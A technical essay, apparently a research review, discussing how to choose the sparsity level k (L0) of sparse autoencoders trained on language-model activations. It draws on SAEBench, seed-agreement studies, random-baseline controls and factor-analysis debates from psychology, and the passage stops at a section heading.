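Lee and colleagues present the method as removing the need to tune k, but at layer 6 the choice of weight changes L0 by a factor of seven. They acknowledge that the default weight needs a better justification. All but one of the resulting L0 values are above 768, the number of dimensions, so accurate reconstruction means little at those values. At layer 6, the default setting had about the same error as a BatchTopK SAE with k = 1,024, which has half as many active latents as the default. With the weight that gave an L0 of 315, the error was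 five times that of a TopK SAE with k = 256.

Decoder overlap and AFA both assume nearly perpendicular features. The L0 estimate from decoder overlap is about 200 for a Gemma model with 2,304 dimensions, while the estimate from AFA is about 2,000 for a GPT-2 model with 768. The published results don't compare the two methods on the same model, but the difference in models seems unlikely to explain why the estimate is ten times higher for the smaller one.

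### Other downstream scores

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with L0s from 20 to 1,000 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a layer that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also studied. The best L0 differed across the benchmark's measures.

| Measure, Gemma 2 2B layer 12 | Best L0 |
|---|---|
| How easily people can interpret latents | Often lower values |
| Compromise across SAEBench measures | 50–150 |
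| Decoder overlap, BatchTopK | About 200 |
| Decoder overlap, JumpReLU | 250–300 |
| RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation | Above 400 |

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, an edit should make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan but still give French as the local language. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most important for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for the other classes still work. *SAEBench* suggests that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which would make both tasks harder. This explanation fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's account of mixing, but *SAEBench* puts the best L0 at least twice as high as they do.

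The result for targeted probe perturbation deserves little weight. In Chanin's audit on synthetic data, scores with ten latents switched off barely correlated with how well an SAE's directions matched the true features. These scores had a rank correlation of −0.69 with firing accuracy, so SAEs that scored higher tended to fire less accurately. On Gemma, scores with 50 or more latents switched off fell as training went on.

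RAVEL's results are harder to dismiss, because its score for separating attributes barely changed when Chanin repeated the evaluation with different random seeds and dropped sharply when he scrambled the decoder. He couldn't compare the score with true features, because RAVEL needs a real language model. RAVEL also covers only certain facts about named entities. Still, someone who wants to edit facts in a model might reasonably choose a higher L0 than someone who wants a short, readable list of active concepts.

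Probing results support a moderate L0 most consistently. *SAEBench*, which used fewer datasets and mainly probed single latents, also found that probing sometimes worked best at a moderate L0, although the differences were small. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 do worse on downstream tasks.

A low probing score can also come from the encoder design rather than a wrong L0. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), scoring latents by cosine similarity, which makes the length of the activation matter less, raised the accuracy of single-latent probes on Qwen3-8B from 0.667 to about 0.81 with equally good reconstruction. The gain was still 8 to 11 percentage points at k = 10 and k = 160. Giving the standard encoder three times as many latents didn't help, since an even larger share of them never fired. Anyone using probing to choose k should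 therefore keep the encoder design fixed.

### The L0 of published SAEs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 of every SAE with a reported value in two public catalogues. Most of these SAEs, including many trained on large models, had an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. They estimate that the correct L0 for Gemma's layer 12 is 200 to 250, while one of the standard SAEs for that layer, from Google's Gemma Scope collection, has an L0 of about 125.

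More recent SAEs mostly use similar values:

- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with target L0s of 80 and 160. They use the two values to show how accuracy changes with sparsity, not as estimates of a correct count.
- Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, chose k = 50 for two speech models after plotting reconstruction error against sparsity.
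- Chanin's own audit used k = 50 and k = 100 at Gemma's layer 12, though only to compare benchmarks.

*SAEBench* recommends testing new designs at L0s from 20 to 200, because earlier work found the most interpretable latents in that range.

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that most of these values are too low. The estimate of about 200 comes from SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a few layers of two models with just over 2,000 dimensions each. The catalogues also include smaller models and narrower SAEs, whose best L0 may well be lower. But for a Gemma-sized model and an SAE with around 32,768 latents, decoder overlap and probing both suggest that an L0 of a few dozen is too low.

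Researchers who rely on the usual reconstruction measures will see little reason to raise L0. When He and colleagues raised it from 80 to 160, the share of variance explained barely changed, but replacing the real activations with the SAE's output generally disrupted the language model's predictions less. The additional latents seem to carry information that matters more to the network than its small share of the variance suggests.

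## Random baselines and agreement between training runs

Psychologists also check a factor solution by comparing it with what the same method finds in data without structure, and by repeating the analysis to see whether the same factors come back. Neither check has to use eigenvalues. SAE researchers have started doing both. Their comparisons with random baselines mostly test whether an SAE found anything at all. Agreement between training runs is more useful for choosing k, because it varies with k.

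### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained three SAE variants on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, each with one part kept at or near its random starting values. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, so training affects only which inputs activate each latent and how strongly. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the network's features, a normal SAE should easily beat all three variants.

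Korznikov and colleagues trained these SAEs at L0s from 80 to 320 and made their main comparison at 160. To measure interpretability, one language model describes a latent and a second uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. The frozen SAEs scored up to 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The frozen SAEs also scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL.

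The last two frozen scores come from different SAEs, as the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma show.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing, so picking the best baseline for each test overstates how well any one baseline performs. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

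The editing score also has a high floor. It averages how often the edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely above that. At layer 19 even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51, so the test can't distinguish good SAEs from bad ones there.

The soft-frozen decoder does well on editing, but it isn't very random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, far more than the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying inside the region where any latent can move, but a latent that points partly towards a feature may be enough for editing. When they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95,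 the editing score fell to 0.68.

I still take the frozen decoder's probing score seriously as a criticism of probing, since it fits Chanin's finding that scrambling the decoder leaves probing accuracy unchanged. But none of this helps much in estimating k. The gap in probing score between trained and frozen SAEs stayed between 0.001 and 0.07 across the sweep, which mostly used one run per setting, and the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.026 between seeds.

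### Random networks and knockoffs

Another control is to train the SAE normally on a network with random weights. Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs trained on such networks can have latents with plausible automatic descriptions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for a randomly initialised GPT-2. A plausible description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the corresponding concept.

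A random network still has some structure. It gives each token its own random vector, so a latent can respond to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing. Other controls are instead too easy to beat. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) built surrogates for SAE features on two small, open Pythia language models and concluded that the surrogates kept so little of the original features' pattern that the comparison tested little.

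Statisticians have a more formal way to limit false discoveries, called knockoffs. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to 512 highly active latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Each latent gets a synthetic copy with the same correlations to the other latents but no extra information about whether a review is positive. A classifier then predicts the sentiment from the real latents and the copies together. The statistic for latent j is

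W = |weight on latent j| − |weight on its copy|

For an irrelevant latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar kept the 129 latents with W of at least 0.158, aiming for no more than 10 per cent false discoveries. The rule allows this only if at most 11 latents have W at or below −0.158.

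Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 per cent carry no signal relevant to the task goes too far, because the method limits false discoveries but not the number of real ones it misses. This limit is also approximate here, because the copies follow a normal distribution while most SAE latents are usually zero.

Knockoffs test whether a latent helps with a particular task. A latent that mixes several features because k is too low could easily pass if one of those features is related to sentiment.

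### A comparison that would bear on k

To choose k, we would need to compare real and random data at several values. Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie proposed this kind of comparison in 2001 for choosing the number of clusters. Their gap statistic compares how tightly the data cluster at each candidate number with the average for random data without clusters. More clusters always give a tighter fit, but the improvement over random data should be largest near the right number.

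*A Simple Approach to Sparse Clustering* (2016) uses the idea to choose how many variables a clustering method should use, with shuffled data as the comparison. That setting applies to the whole dataset, so it isn't equivalent to k, but the same procedure would work for an SAE:

1. Generate random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.
2. Train SAEs of the same width on both datasets at each k.
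3. Subtract the share of variance left unexplained in the real activations from the share left unexplained in the random data, and look for the k with the largest gap.

Matching the covariance matters. With shuffled data, as in parallel analysis, an SAE would get credit for finding correlations that PCA could find.

In the example of three arrows in two dimensions, suppose each data point is a single arrow, and all three arrows are equally long and equally common. An SAE with k = 1 can then reconstruct every point. On normal data with the same covariance, three evenly spaced latents with k = 1 leave about 29 per cent of the variance unexplained. With k = 2, they reconstruct both datasets perfectly, because every point in the plane is a non-negative combination of two arrows. The gap between the two datasets is therefore largest at k = 1, the correct value.

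If each point is instead the sum of two arrows, the gap is still largest at k = 1, because three reversed arrows describe the same data with one latent per point. So even in an ideal case, the method finds the sparsest description, which may not match how the data was generated.

The result would be harder to interpret on language models. Activation vectors whose lengths vary for reasons unrelated to sparsity would also differ from normal data. When k is too low, mixed latents lower the error on real activations, which could put the largest gap at a k below the true L0. A measure other than reconstruction error, such as agreement between seeds, might work better.

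There seems to be no published sweep of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues varied L0, but they randomised parts of the SAE and not the data. Even when they drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the activations' covariance, the data were real. Gerasimov and colleagues used a random network, but kept the SAE settings from their main experiment, where k is 64. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used only an L0 of 32. Compute shouldn't be the obstacle. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, so eight values of k with three seeds on both datasets would take about 24 days on one GPU, or one day on 24 GPUs.

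### Replicating factors

In split-half replication, an analyst divides the respondents into two random halves, runs a factor analysis on each, and checks whether the factors match. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If an item has loading λᵢ on a factor in one half and λ′ᵢ on the corresponding factor in the other, then

φ = Σ λᵢλ′ᵢ / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ λ′ᵢ²)

φ is the cosine similarity between the two columns of loadings. For loadings of 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 in one half and 0.6, 0.7, 0 and 0.2 in the other, φ is 0.98. Psychologists commonly treat two factors as the same when φ is above 0.95.

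Replication can also help an analyst choose the number of factors. The analyst extracts one factor from each half of the data, then two, and so on, and stops when the additional factors no longer match. Factors fitted to chance correlations should differ between the halves.

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010, repeats an analysis on many random half-samples and keeps whatever appears in a large share of them. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each latent in one of them, counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

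A threshold of 0.7 would be very lenient for questionnaires. Two factors with loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 emphasise different items but still have a congruence of 0.66. The same threshold is much stricter in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where a random direction's best match among 16,384 others would have a similarity of only about 0.14. Even there, a match doesn't mean that two latents are the same, because at a similarity of 0.7 about half of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

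The larger difference is that psychologists change the respondents between runs, because their samples are small, while SAE researchers usually keep the data and change the random seed that sets the initial weights. Results therefore differ between seeds because training settles on different solutions for the same data. This is the problem of other local minima, which the theorems on dictionary learning do not resolve.

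### Agreement between seeds

SAEs trained on the same data share only some of their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) count a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both pair it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

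Gerasimov and colleagues give the most detailed figures broken down by L0 and SAE design, all for SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
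| TopK | 48 | 88% | 56% | 8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84% | 62% | 5% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary at several values of k at once, much like the two-value method that worked on synthetic data. It has far more stable latents than TopK at the same L0, but its reconstruction is slightly worse.

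Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK SAEs more consistent between training runs than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found the L1 design more consistent. Song and colleagues used the MCC from the synthetic tests, but matched the latents of two SAEs with each other instead of with known features. On Pythia-160M, TopK reached 0.82 and the L1 SAE only 0.47. Dead latents may explain much of the L1 SAE's low score, because Song and colleagues found many latents in their L1 SAEs that never or hardly ever fired. Training barely changes the direction of such a latent, so there is no reason to expect it to match a latent from another run.

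Width has no consistent effect on agreement between training runs. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, wider SAEs agreed less. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the share of stable latents fell from 56 to 48 per cent as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. But at layer 4 of GPT-2, the share rose from 34 to 39 per cent.

More training reduces the share of unstable latents, up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, that share fell to about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens and had nearly stopped falling. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report the lowest published agreement between seeds. Only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of latents matched, using TopK SAEs with k = 64 on three language models and pruned versions of them. They attribute this to the many equivalent ways to decompose an activation, but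 short training probably explains it, because they used only 1.5 million tokens, repeated at least 27 times.

Sharing a random seed can also inflate agreement between training runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. In the extreme case, two decoders with the same seed, frozen at initialization, would agree perfectly without having learned anything.

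### Does agreement peak at some L0?

For TopK on GPT-2, agreement between runs falls steadily from k = 32 to k = 80, with no peak. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as k rises. The fall is probably a real effect of k. A higher k makes the average latent fire more often, and latents that fire more often tend to agree more between runs, so the change in firing frequency alone should have raised agreement.

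Song and colleagues tested k at 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 and reported the value with the highest agreement for each design.

| Design | Best L0, Pythia-160M layer 8 | Agreement | Best L0, Gemma 2 2B layer 12 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.82 | 80 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.77 | 80 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.63 | 80 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 40 | 0.49 | 40 | 0.74 |

On Pythia, agreement between training runs was highest at the lowest value tested for three of the four designs, so any peak could be below the tested range. On Gemma, agreement peaked within the range for all four. We would expect this if Gemma's larger activation space holds more active features, but the Gemma results come from only two seeds.

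Song and colleagues also varied k on synthetic data with 40 features in eight dimensions, where eight features were active at a time. The latents matched the true features best at k = 8, and the match worsened faster below 8 than above it. They recommend choosing k for real networks by looking for high agreement between runs, but this experiment measured recovery of the true features instead. Eight is also the number of dimensions, and any eight linearly independent directions can reproduce every vector in that space, so the peak might reflect the number of dimensions as much as the true L0.

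Their other synthetic tests show that runs can recover the true features well but agree less well with each other. With 160 latents for 80 features, the match to the true features was 0.95 but the match between runs was 0.77, because several latents fitted each feature about equally well and different runs paired up different ones.

### Consistent but wrong

High agreement doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, since every run could learn the same wrong ones. This is especially likely when k is too low. In the earlier example with two perpendicular features and k = 1, every run that trained perfectly without an offset would learn the first feature and the sum of both, so the second latent would be wrong every time. Song and colleagues also warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean k is too low.

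When k is too high, many dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, so training runs with different seeds can learn different ones. Agreement between runs should therefore fall as k rises above the true L0, but it won't necessarily fall when k is too low. This makes seed agreement more useful for detecting a k that is too high, whereas decoder overlap mainly detects one that is too low.

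Gerasimov and colleagues' random-network control partly answers the objection. When they trained SAEs on the randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply, so agreement depends on the activations and does not come from SAE training alone. Measuring agreement also revealed a failure that automatic descriptions missed.

Stable latents also matter more to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones, so many unstable latents seem to respond to fragments of words. Stable latents could still be mixtures, because a latent that blends two common features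 would also fire often and matter to the predictions.

An SAE can find real structure even when its training runs disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model with 80 features spread across 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, although the runs found roughly the same plane. The uniqueness theorem guarantees almost nothing about the features in the plane, because directions in a plane have a spark of at most 3. The unstable latents on GPT-2 also span similar subspaces across runs. Some features might therefore show low agreement at any k.

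Matching directions may also be the wrong test for some purposes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting the number of matched pairs in which removing either latent has the same effect on the network's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

Agreement between training runs and decoder overlap give conflicting estimates of the best k at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If agreement detects a k that is too high and decoder overlap detects one that is too low, the two together should give a range. But Song and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs agreed most at k = 80, which puts the peak between 40 and 160 given the values tested, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the lowest decoder overlap at about 200. Song and colleagues' SAEs had twice as many latents, and a wider SAE should have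 a higher best L0, so the difference in width makes the conflict worse.

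## One number, many numbers or none

Decoder overlap and agreement between runs give different values of k for the same layer of Gemma. One of the measures may be poor, or the layer may have no single correct k. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether a set of test scores has a true number of factors, and their arguments apply quite well here.

### Major and minor factors

Many small influences, which psychologists call minor factors, affect how people answer a questionnaire. For example, two items might share an unusual word or remind some respondents of school. Tucker, Koopman and Linn, in *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices* (1969), simulated data that resembled real data more closely than data generated by the exact factor model, partly by adding large numbers of minor factors.

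MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (2001), in *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, give two more reasons why the factor model is never exactly right. Factors can affect answers nonlinearly, and loadings can differ from person to person. Following a 1991 paper by Robert MacCallum and Ledyard Tucker, they add a term h to the factor model for everything it gets wrong:

x = Λf + ε + h

When h isn't zero, maximum likelihood and least squares give different loadings even with data from the whole population, because they measure misfit differently. MacCallum and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no single true set of loadings. If language-model activations are only approximately sparse, we should likewise expect different SAE designs to have different best values of k, however much data they train on.

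Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, apply this to the number of factors. They call the search for the true number ill posed, and ask instead which number is best for a stated goal, such as describing the population as accurately as a simple model can or predicting new samples. They use a 30-item questionnaire on students' values, designed around three factors, to show how much the answers can differ. They fitted models to data from 212 students and tested them on data from 213 others.

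| Criterion | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| BIC | 3 |
| Misfit per degree of freedom, lower confidence limit | 4 |
| Misfit per degree of freedom, point estimate | 5 |
| Prediction of the other 213 students | 7 |
| AIC | 8 |

(The paper's text says that the lower confidence limit favours three factors, but its table marks four.)

In their simulations, the number of factors that best predicted new data also grew with the sample. With 100 people, it was usually close to the number of major factors. With 3,000, it was often higher, because minor factors can be estimated well enough to be useful in a larger sample. SAE researchers have so much data that prediction gives them hardly any reason to stop adding directions, so they have to base the limit on something else, such as how many latents a person can read.

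### The case for a real count

Some psychologists reply that the number of causes is a fact about the world, and that a researcher should investigate a small misfit instead of tolerating it. A more modest reply is that the major factors can be real even if the model is inexact. In both simulated and real data, MacCallum and colleagues found that, on average, misfit did not make samples worse at recovering the population's major factors. Their comparison takes the fitting method as given, so it is better evidence that the major factors are stable than that they are unique.

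*Constructs, Components, and Factor models* notes that Raymond Cattell, who invented the scree test, and MacCallum both thought that data reflect many more factors than there are measured variables. This resembles superposition. Psychologists settled for estimating the major factors because they had no way to recover the rest, but SAE researchers hope that sparsity lets them recover far more features than there are dimensions.

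A wrong count could also have effects that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that steering with a mixed latent can push a network towards combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. They suspect this partly explains why steering with SAEs often disappoints. If they are right, raising k to the correct value should make steering more predictable, which would be hard to explain if k were only a matter of taste.

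### Three views of k

On the *fixed-count view*, activations meet the three conditions for a true L0: fixed directions, features that are clearly on or off, and a unique sparse description. The number of features active on each input is then a fact about the network, and a good SAE should have the same number of active latents on average.

On the *variable-count view*, features are real but no single k suits every case. Inputs contain different numbers of features, latents need different thresholds, and a small dictionary can represent only some of the features. These premises are hard to dispute, and they are compatible with a true L0 because L0 is an average over inputs. But they imply that an SAE can have the right average and still activate the wrong latents.

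On the *usefulness view*, no sparse description is exactly true, and several approximate the activations about equally well, so researchers should choose the one that best serves their purpose. The weak point is the inference that no count is correct because every description is approximate. A slightly wrong description can still be much better than its rivals and give a clear count of active latents.

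Whether a feature is recoverable can also depend on how one decodes the activations. Shi and colleagues give an example with two sparse features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Requiring 90 per cent accuracy would therefore give a count of two recoverable features with the ReLU decoder and none with a linear one. A defender of the fixed-count view could answer that the network's own later layers are the decoder that matters.

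### Is a golden retriever one feature or three?

Suppose a network represents a golden retriever as the sum of three perpendicular directions, a for "animal", d for "dog" and g for "golden retriever", each with a strength of 1. Other dogs are a + d, and other animals are just a. Counting the directions gives three active features for a golden retriever.

An SAE could instead have one latent for a, one for a + d and one for a + d + g, and reconstruct each of these tokens perfectly with one active latent. If 50 per cent of animal tokens are about animals other than dogs, 40 per cent about other dogs and 10 per cent about golden retrievers, the average number of active latents per token is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.6 with a separate latent for each feature and 1 with the combined latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention that SAEs do improve their sparsity by mixing features from a hierarchy, which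 is called feature absorption.

If the strengths are fixed, the activations alone give no reason to prefer 1.6 to 1, but varying strengths would provide some evidence. If the three strengths are α, δ and γ, the combined latents need values of α − δ, δ − γ and γ, so usually three of them must be active too. They can't represent the activations when "dog" is stronger than "animal", because an SAE can't use negative values. A researcher could look for this in a real network.

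We need a rule for which categories are features before we can count them, and being readable by later layers is too broad a rule. A later neuron could read "animal" from the golden retriever's activation, so "animal" would count as present. But "mammal", "pet" and "has fur" may be readable too, and counting everything readable would give a number far above any k in use. In SynthSAEBench, the generator determines which categories are features, and a golden retriever would add three to the count.

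### What a larger dictionary does to the count

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied how latents change as dictionaries grow. They used eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B. Their method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller GPT-2 SAE, they classed it as novel and added it. Otherwise, they used it to replace the similar latents there.

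Adding novel latents raised L0, and swapping in the similar ones lowered it on average. Both steps improved reconstruction on average. So a larger dictionary can push the count either way:

- A latent for something the smaller SAE missed adds one to the count whenever it fires. This is also why, in the earlier synthetic test, the best L0 was about 7.6 for a small SAE when the true L0 was 11.
- A general latent that splits into specific ones can leave the count unchanged. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. If one of these fires where the general latent used to, the count is still one. If the general latent also survives, the count is two.
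- A latent that combines several others lowers the count. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square takes two active latents. A larger SAE has nine latents, one for each combination, and needs only one.

They also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that latents are often not basic units and that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, though they are unsure whether basic units exist.

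The Einstein example doesn't rule out a separate feature for Einstein. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" describe Max Planck just as well, so the network must represent something more to tell the two apart. Einstein could be a feature that comes with several others, as in the golden retriever example.

We could test which description is better by training both SAEs on data without blue squares. Suppose the six colour and shape directions are linearly independent. The SAE with separate colours and shapes can still reconstruct a blue square perfectly. The SAE with combined latents can't, because it would have to add "blue circle" to "red square" and subtract "red circle", and its latents can't take negative values. If separate latents generalise better to new combinations in a language model, that would be a reason to count two features, whatever the sparsity penalty favours.

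### Days on a circle

Some features don't lie along a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found a group of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle. One could describe a weekday as one circular feature, two coordinates in a plane, or one of seven separate points. An SAE with one latent per day could reconstruct seven fixed points perfectly with a single active latent.

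If the feature can take any position on the circle, the count depends on how much error we accept. Suppose an SAE has n evenly spaced latents and activates only the nearest one. The share of variance it misses is

1/2 − sin(2π/n)/(4π/n)

This is 18 per cent for four latents, 5 per cent for eight and 0.6 per cent for 24. If two latents are active at once, a total of four is enough for perfect reconstruction. A curved feature can therefore take up dozens of latents in the dictionary while adding only one or two to k.

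Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, and the loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of latents. They worry that a large SAE might spend its latents on covering common curved features instead of learning rare ones. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α and all features are curved, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows only as

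N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, ten times as many latents would find only about 6.8 times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, but an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents were used to represent the curved feature. Since only a few of those would need to be active at once, the average L0 would hardly reveal the problem.

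Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they varied the distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped covering the shape with ever more latents. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent with a fixed threshold can't select the same range of angles at every distance. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires within about 26 degrees of its direction at a distance of 1, within 63 degrees at a distance of 2, and never at 0.5. TopK ranks latents against each other, so with equal biases it would pick the same ones at any distance, and the reassuring result may not hold for TopK SAEs.

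### Too high and too low at once

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a hint that latents in the same SAE need different settings. They projected activations from Gemma's layer 12 onto the latent directions of BatchTopK SAEs and plotted all the projections together. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the projections spread widely around zero, as they would expect if many latents were mixed. At 200 the spread was much narrower. At 750 it was narrower still, but a large hump of projections also appeared above 10. They suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others.

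For example, suppose one feature has a strength of 5 when active and interference of up to 1 when inactive, while another has a strength of 50 and interference of up to 10. A threshold of 3 would work for the first feature and 30 for the second, but BatchTopK uses the same threshold for both. If that threshold is 8, the first latent never fires and the second sometimes fires when it shouldn't. These errors could cancel out in the average, so L0 could be exactly right even though both latents are wrong.

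The plot is only weak evidence, because it pools all the latents. The hump might come from a few latents that point along the average activation. Plotting each latent separately would show whether the hump and the narrow peak come from different latents. JumpReLU SAEs perform well at high L0, which fits the explanation, but they also train differently from BatchTopK SAEs.

### Giving each input its own k

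*AdaptiveK* sets k according to how complex the text is. GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,024-token passages from 0 to 10 on aspects such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. A linear probe trained on these ratings predicts them from the activation at the last token. On Pythia-70M, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72, so they accounted for about half of the variation. More flexible predictors did about equally well. A fixed formula converts the predicted rating into k, which ranged from 103 to 394 in one example on Pythia-160M.

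This shows that activations contain information about how complex a passage is. But the formula makes k rise with predicted complexity, and training the SAE can't change that. The rating also describes a whole passage, while k applies to a single activation. A comma in a philosophy paper might have fewer active features than "Canada" in a children's book. *AdaptiveK* reports better reconstruction and interpretability than SAEs with a fixed k, so varying k seems to help, but that doesn't show that 394 features were active on the hardest text.

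In *SoftSAE*, a small network learns to choose k for each input, and a penalty discourages the average k from exceeding a budget set by the trainer. The SAE therefore learns how to distribute latents across inputs, but the trainer largely determines how many it uses overall. It uses fewer latents for plain images with one object and more for images with text and several objects. The abstract says the method selects "the right number of features for each concept".

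Varying the number of latents per input can lower reconstruction error without matching the number of features in each input. For a fixed total number of latents, error is lowest when one more latent would reduce it by about the same amount on every input. Suppose two activations have the same structure but squared lengths of 100 and 400, and each additional latent removes 5 per cent of the remaining error on either one. The best allocation gives the longer activation ln 4 / −ln 0.95 ≈ 27 more latents. Rescaling activations to the same length would remove this effect, but an input that is harder to reconstruct still might not contain more features.

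Synthetic data would provide a better test, because the number of active features on each input is known. A researcher could check whether the chosen k follows that number among activations of the same length. On a language model, they could check whether independently trained SAEs use more latents on the same inputs. Agreement would be a good sign but not proof, since the SAEs might all use more latents on harder inputs, however many features are active.

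### Different purposes, different k

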